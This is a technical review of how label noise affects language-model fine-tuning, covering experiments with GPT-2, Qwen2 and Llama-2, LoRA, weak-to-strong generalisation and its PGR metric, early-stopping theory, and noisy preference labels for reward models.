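*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares the pretrained models GPT-2 (124 million weights), Qwen2 (500 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion). The models judged whether Yelp reviews were positive or negative, answered questions about a passage, and translated English into French. To create label noise, the experimenters reversed review labels or replaced correct answers and translations with unrelated ones. In other runs, they kept the labels intact and added typing or grammatical errors to the input text. All runs used the AdamW optimiser and a cosine schedule.

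The table gives test scores at each rate of label noise. F1 measures overlap with the correct answer, and BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation. Both are out of 100.

| Task (measure) | Model | Peak learning rate | Epochs | No noise | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews (accuracy, %) | GPT-2 | 0.00005 | 3 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Reviews (accuracy, %) | Qwen2 | 0.00005 | 3 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
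| Reviews (accuracy, %) | Llama-2 | 0.0001 | 3 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions (F1) | GPT-2 | 0.00002 | 3 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| Questions (F1) | Qwen2 | 0.00002 | 2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Questions (F1) | Llama-2 | 0.0002 | 2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Translation (BLEU) | GPT-2 | 0.00005 | 30 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Translation (BLEU) | Qwen2 | 0.0002 | 3 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
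| Translation (BLEU) | Llama-2 | 0.0001 | 10 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

At ρ = 0.4, label noise lowered scores by an average of 21% relative to the clean runs. Typing and grammatical errors usually changed scores by less than three points and sometimes raised them.

Label noise can therefore do harm even in a short training run. GPT-2 lost almost 16 percentage points of accuracy in three epochs on 10,000 reviews. With batches of 32, that is about 940 updates, compared with almost 47,000 for a typical run of 120 epochs on CIFAR-10. Some of the loss probably comes from the choice of labels to flip. In a separate comparison, GPT-2 scored 75.5%, the same as in the table, when the experimenters flipped the labels of especially influential examples, and 82.3% when they flipped labels at random.

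Even the random flips lowered the test score by nine points, although 60% of the labels were still right. In most image experiments, a network this early in training would predict the true class of most mislabelled examples. GPT-2 may have memorised some errors, or it may have learned the task less well from conflicting labels. Test scores cannot distinguish these explanations, and the study did not track the model's predictions on mislabelled training examples.

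The results also vary greatly between runs. With 40% of the review labels flipped, Llama-2 scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2% in three further runs that differed only in their random seed. The last score is far below the 50% that guessing would give. The model has to write out its answer, and it scored only 1.1% before fine-tuning, so some of its errors in the 27.2% run may have been answers that matched neither label. The table reports single runs, which vary too much for fine comparisons. This variation probably also explains why Llama-2 did better on questions at ρ = 0.4 than at ρ = 0.3.

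The study used only one learning rate and one number of epochs for each model on each task, so it does not test either as a defence. GPT-2's translation score fell by 64% after 30 epochs, while Llama-2's fell by 3% after ten. The longer training may have worsened the damage, but GPT-2 is also much smaller and could hardly translate even after training on correct data.

The study compared the insides of models trained on clean and noisy labels, using a similarity score that equals 1 when two models arrange the test examples in the same way. Two clean models with different random seeds scored at least 0.89, while models trained on noisy labels scored between 0.11 and 0.42 against clean ones. The differences were generally largest in later layers, which hold more information about the task and changed even for test examples on which the model's answer stayed the same. This matches an earlier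 finding that later layers of image networks are more vulnerable to wrong labels. It gives some reason to try stopping training at different times for different layers in language models, though the study did not do so.

### Phases of learning and low-rank updates

According to *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Tänzer and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, on noisy labels to find names in text. They observed a familiar order of learning, with three phases they called fitting, settling and memorisation. In the last phase, the model's internal representations of mislabelled examples drifted. If fine-tuning ends during the settling phase, before memorisation, an early-stopping rule has little benefit.

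Networks do not always fit correct labels before wrong ones, and those trained on modular addition fitted the wrong labels first. Robustness also depends on the type of noise, as it does for images. Zhu and colleagues (2022) found BERT robust to artificial label noise but much less accurate with realistic errors that depend on the input.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, limits what fine-tuning can change. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and learns only a correction to it:

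W + BA

For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, B might have eight columns and A eight rows. Training then adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Kim and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA and similar methods were generally more robust than full fine-tuning at noise rates of 20% to 60%, which they attributed to the model's smaller capacity to memorise.

The 2026 study found no such benefit. With 40% of review labels flipped, GPT-2 reached 73.9% with LoRA and 75.5% with full fine-tuning. Three epochs may have been too few for full fine-tuning to memorise much, in which case limiting memorisation would not help. A low-rank correction can also be large compared with the dataset, which had only 10,000 reviews. At rank 8, the correction to one 768-by-768 matrix, a typical size in GPT-2, has 12,288 adjustable numbers. LoRA is therefore not a dependable substitute for checking when to stop.

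### Learning from a weaker model

Wrong labels can also come from another model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI asked what happens when a strong pretrained model learns from the labels of a weaker one. They were interested in future AI systems whose work people cannot reliably judge, and they used the weak model as a stand-in for human supervisors. The experiment has three steps:

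1. Fine-tune a small model on true labels, then use it to label new examples. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling for the student.

If the student is more accurate than its supervisor, weak-to-strong generalisation has occurred. Burns and colleagues measure it by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

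PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that only copies its supervisor has a PGR of zero.

The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language classification tasks, chess puzzles, and a task of predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors. On the language tasks, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size.

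A student model can outperform the weaker model that supervises it because it already has much of the ability the task requires, and the supervisor's labels only have to indicate which task to perform. But unlike random label flips, a weak supervisor's mistakes tend to repeat on similar inputs, so the student can learn to predict them too.

Burns and colleagues counteracted this with a confidence loss, an added term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor. On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It was slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students.

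### Stopping by weak labels or true ones

The language runs lasted two epochs, and Burns and colleagues chose the stopping point by agreement with the weak labels on held-out examples. To measure how much a better stopping point could have helped, they also selected the point where accuracy on the true test labels was highest. The next table gives the gains in percentage points of PGR, not of accuracy.

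| Task and training method | Stopping by true labels, compared with | Gain in PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks, plain | End of training | 15 points |
| Language tasks, plain | Stopping by weak labels | 10 points |
| Language tasks, plain, large gaps between models | Stopping by weak labels | 15 points |
| Language tasks, confidence loss, large gaps | Stopping by weak labels | About 5 points |
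| Preference prediction, plain | End of training | About 5 points |

If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, 15 points of performance gap recovered (PGR) equal 4.5 points of accuracy when the ceiling is 90%, but only 1.5 when it is 70%. Burns and colleagues also warn that choosing the best of many noisy measurements slightly overstates the best accuracy.

Early stopping helps less with the confidence loss, which suggests that the loss already keeps the student from learning some of the supervisor's errors. Similarly, in the image results, early stopping matters less if another method limits memorisation.

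Weak labels are a poor guide to when to stop training because a student can score higher on them by copying the supervisor's errors. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Partway through training, the student is right on 65 of those 70 and on 15 of the other 30, so its accuracy is 80%. It agrees with the supervisor on the 65 questions both get right and the 15 both get wrong, so agreement is also 80%. Later, the student is right on 69 of the 70 but on 3 of the 30. Its accuracy falls to 72% while its agreement with the supervisor rises to 96%. A stopping rule based on weak labels would keep the later, worse model. The guarantee for noisy validation sets under symmetric noise does not extend to errors the student can predict.

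Using true labels to decide when to stop training does not work for this problem, because the same labels are used to measure success and would not exist for a task that people cannot judge. A separate set of true validation labels would make the procedure legitimate, but the student would then no longer depend on weak supervision alone.

More unlabelled data cannot replace the missing labels. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for linear students trained with squared error. In their example, u, z and v are independent random signs, each +1 or −1. The supervisor predicts 2u + z + v, and the student can learn the first two terms but not v. Consider two possibilities for the true value:

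| True value | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

The inputs and predictions are identical in both cases, so we need true labels to tell whether the student is better than its supervisor. If a larger student learned v late in training, it would end with the supervisor's error. Stopping before it learned v would hurt in the first case and help in the second. Li and Cai show that some true labels can settle such questions, and that the number needed to choose between supervisors does not depend on how many features the student has.

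### Theory in which stopping is essential

Medvedev and colleagues (2025) proved that a student can surpass its teacher even if the two differ only in width, provided the student's training stops early. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, extend this analysis to all stopping times. The teacher and student each have one hidden layer with fixed random weights, and only the output layer is trained, on squared error. The teacher fits the true function as well as its limited number of hidden units allows. The student is infinitely wide and learns from the teacher's predictions on the entire input distribution, as if it had unlimited data.

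As in least squares, the student has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−λt) of a component with curvature λ by time t. With enough time, it learns every component of the teacher's predictions and matches the teacher, so its PGR falls to zero.

The benefit of stopping follows from how the teacher errs. Scale the true function so that its average squared value is 1, and let E be the teacher's squared error. The teacher's best fit then consists of 1 − E times the true function, plus unrelated errors with a total squared size of E(1 − E). The error has two parts:

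E² + E(1 − E) = E

A student that learned the first part of the teacher's prediction and none of the unrelated errors would have a squared error of only E², or 0.0001 if E = 0.01.

Suppose the true function has curvature 1 and the unrelated errors have curvature 0.001. At t = 10, the student has learned almost all of the true function that the teacher's predictions contain and 1% of the unrelated errors, so its squared error is about 0.0001. By t = 1,000, it has learned 63% of the errors and its squared error is 0.004. By t = 10,000, its squared error is almost equal to the teacher's, which is 0.01.

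For simple target functions, Oliveira and Paquette show that a well-chosen stopping time reduces the student's error to the order of E², and that no stopping time can do better than E². Their results assume that certain approximations from random matrix theory hold for these networks, an assumption their simulations support.

A function with several components may have no ideal stopping time. In one of their examples, the function has a large, simple component and a small, complex one. By the time the student has learned the complex component, it has also started to copy the teacher's errors on the simple one. With ten input dimensions, and ignoring constants, the teacher's error is about 0.001 and the student's lowest error is 0.00001, which is ten times the square of the teacher's error. If the teacher is too narrow to represent a component, the student cannot recover it at any stopping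 time. The student's error is at best a constant factor smaller than the teacher's, regardless of the number of input dimensions.

An explicit penalty can take the place of stopping, but it does not help against every kind of teacher. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study linear models with ridge penalties, where the teacher learns from a limited number of noisy labels. The teacher's best penalty is

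noise variance × number of features / number of training examples

If the teacher's penalty is at or above this value, a student with an ordinary ridge penalty cannot be more accurate than the teacher. If the teacher's penalty is lower, the student can make up for the missing regularisation, though a student with more features than examples can do so only under further conditions. A student whose penalty favours the features that matter for the task can be more accurate than even an optimally tuned teacher.

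### Theory in which stopping is optional

Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, train the student on a finite dataset and let it learn its own features. Each input contains random noise and two signals that indicate the class. Signals can be easy, like a dog's face, or hard, like its tail. The teacher, a linear network, can learn only the easy ones. It labels inputs with at least one easy signal almost perfectly, but does no better than chance when both are hard. The student, a two-layer convolutional network, can learn the hard signals from inputs that contain one of each kind, because the teacher labels those almost perfectly.

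When data are scarce, the student then reaches a low training loss mainly by memorising the noise in each input, and it fits every label, including the teacher's errors. If the training set is still large enough for the student to learn the hard signals, its test error is close to zero without early stopping. Otherwise, the student continues to misclassify a substantial share of inputs that have only hard signals.

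When data are abundant, the student learns the signals before it can memorise the noise. Oh and colleagues prove that, at a suitable stopping time, the student predicts the true class of every training example, including those the teacher labelled wrongly. They also observed in simulations that further training causes harm, though they do not prove this. The teacher in these simulations had a test accuracy of 85.1%. With 75 training examples, the student's final accuracy was close to the teacher's. With 2,000, the student fitted the labels and still ended more accurate than the teacher. With 20,000, its accuracy was nearly perfect early in training and then fell.

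They suggest that, once the student has fitted the clean examples, mislabelled inputs that contain only hard signals dominate the updates and push the student to unlearn those signals.

A test with altered MNIST digits showed a similar but weak pattern. After 300 epochs, the student was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the teacher with 500 examples, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000, and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. The student's accuracy had a standard deviation of one to four points across the five runs at each size, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

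This theory and that of Medvedev and colleagues assume training sets of different sizes. Suppose a supervisor labels every sarcastic review "positive". A student that matches the supervisor's labels on all possible reviews must repeat this mistake every time, so it can outperform the supervisor only if it stops training before it matches them completely. A student with a finite training set may fit its few sarcastic reviews as exceptions and still classify new ones correctly, as in the kernel model where memorisation can be harmless. With more data, the student has more of these exceptions to fit, and fitting them all comes closer to learning the supervisor's rule.

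*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) gives an extreme example in which early stopping is unnecessary. Its linear student can represent the teacher exactly and fits all of the teacher's labels, which are hardly better than random guesses. With enough of these labels, the student's accuracy on new examples still approaches 100%. This depends on the student's features emphasising the true direction more strongly than the teacher's do. There are also many more features than examples, so the student can fit the errors without affecting most new predictions.

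Real fine-tuning probably falls between the cases these theories describe, because the training set is finite but a weak model's errors recur across many examples. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller ones, even without early stopping, so capacity alone does not predict how far a student will copy those errors.

### Preference labels

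Many chatbots learn from human preferences. People compare two answers to the same request, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Each comparison is a label with two possible values, so a wrong or careless comparison is label noise.

Preference prediction was the hardest task for the students in Burns and colleagues' experiments, who usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap and almost never more than 20%. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch. The student was probably learning the supervisor's general tendencies, which also apply to new comparisons. Repetition cannot explain the decline, because the student had not yet seen any example twice.

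With this timing, a developer who measures accuracy once per epoch will miss the peak. The Label Wave method, which counts how many predictions change from one epoch to the next, has no earlier epoch to compare with. Either method would have to evaluate a fixed set of comparisons several times within the first epoch. These experiments concern the stopping point, so they do not show whether a higher or lower learning rate would have prevented the decline.

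The wrong labels in this task came from a weak model, and the "true" labels were the choices of human labellers, who also make mistakes. Random mistakes in the test labels would not bias the PGR. With two classes, they shrink every difference in accuracy by the same factor, 1 − 2ρ, which cancels out of the ratio. For example, if the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 63% and the ceiling is 75%, the PGR is 20%. At ρ = 0.2, the measured accuracies would be 56%, 57.8% and 65%, and the PGR would still be 20%, though measuring it as precisely would require a larger test set.

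If labellers share a bias, such as a tendency to prefer longer answers regardless of quality, the ceiling model learns it too, and the test counts it as correct. Stopping at the highest measured accuracy could then select a reward model that has learned the bias particularly well.
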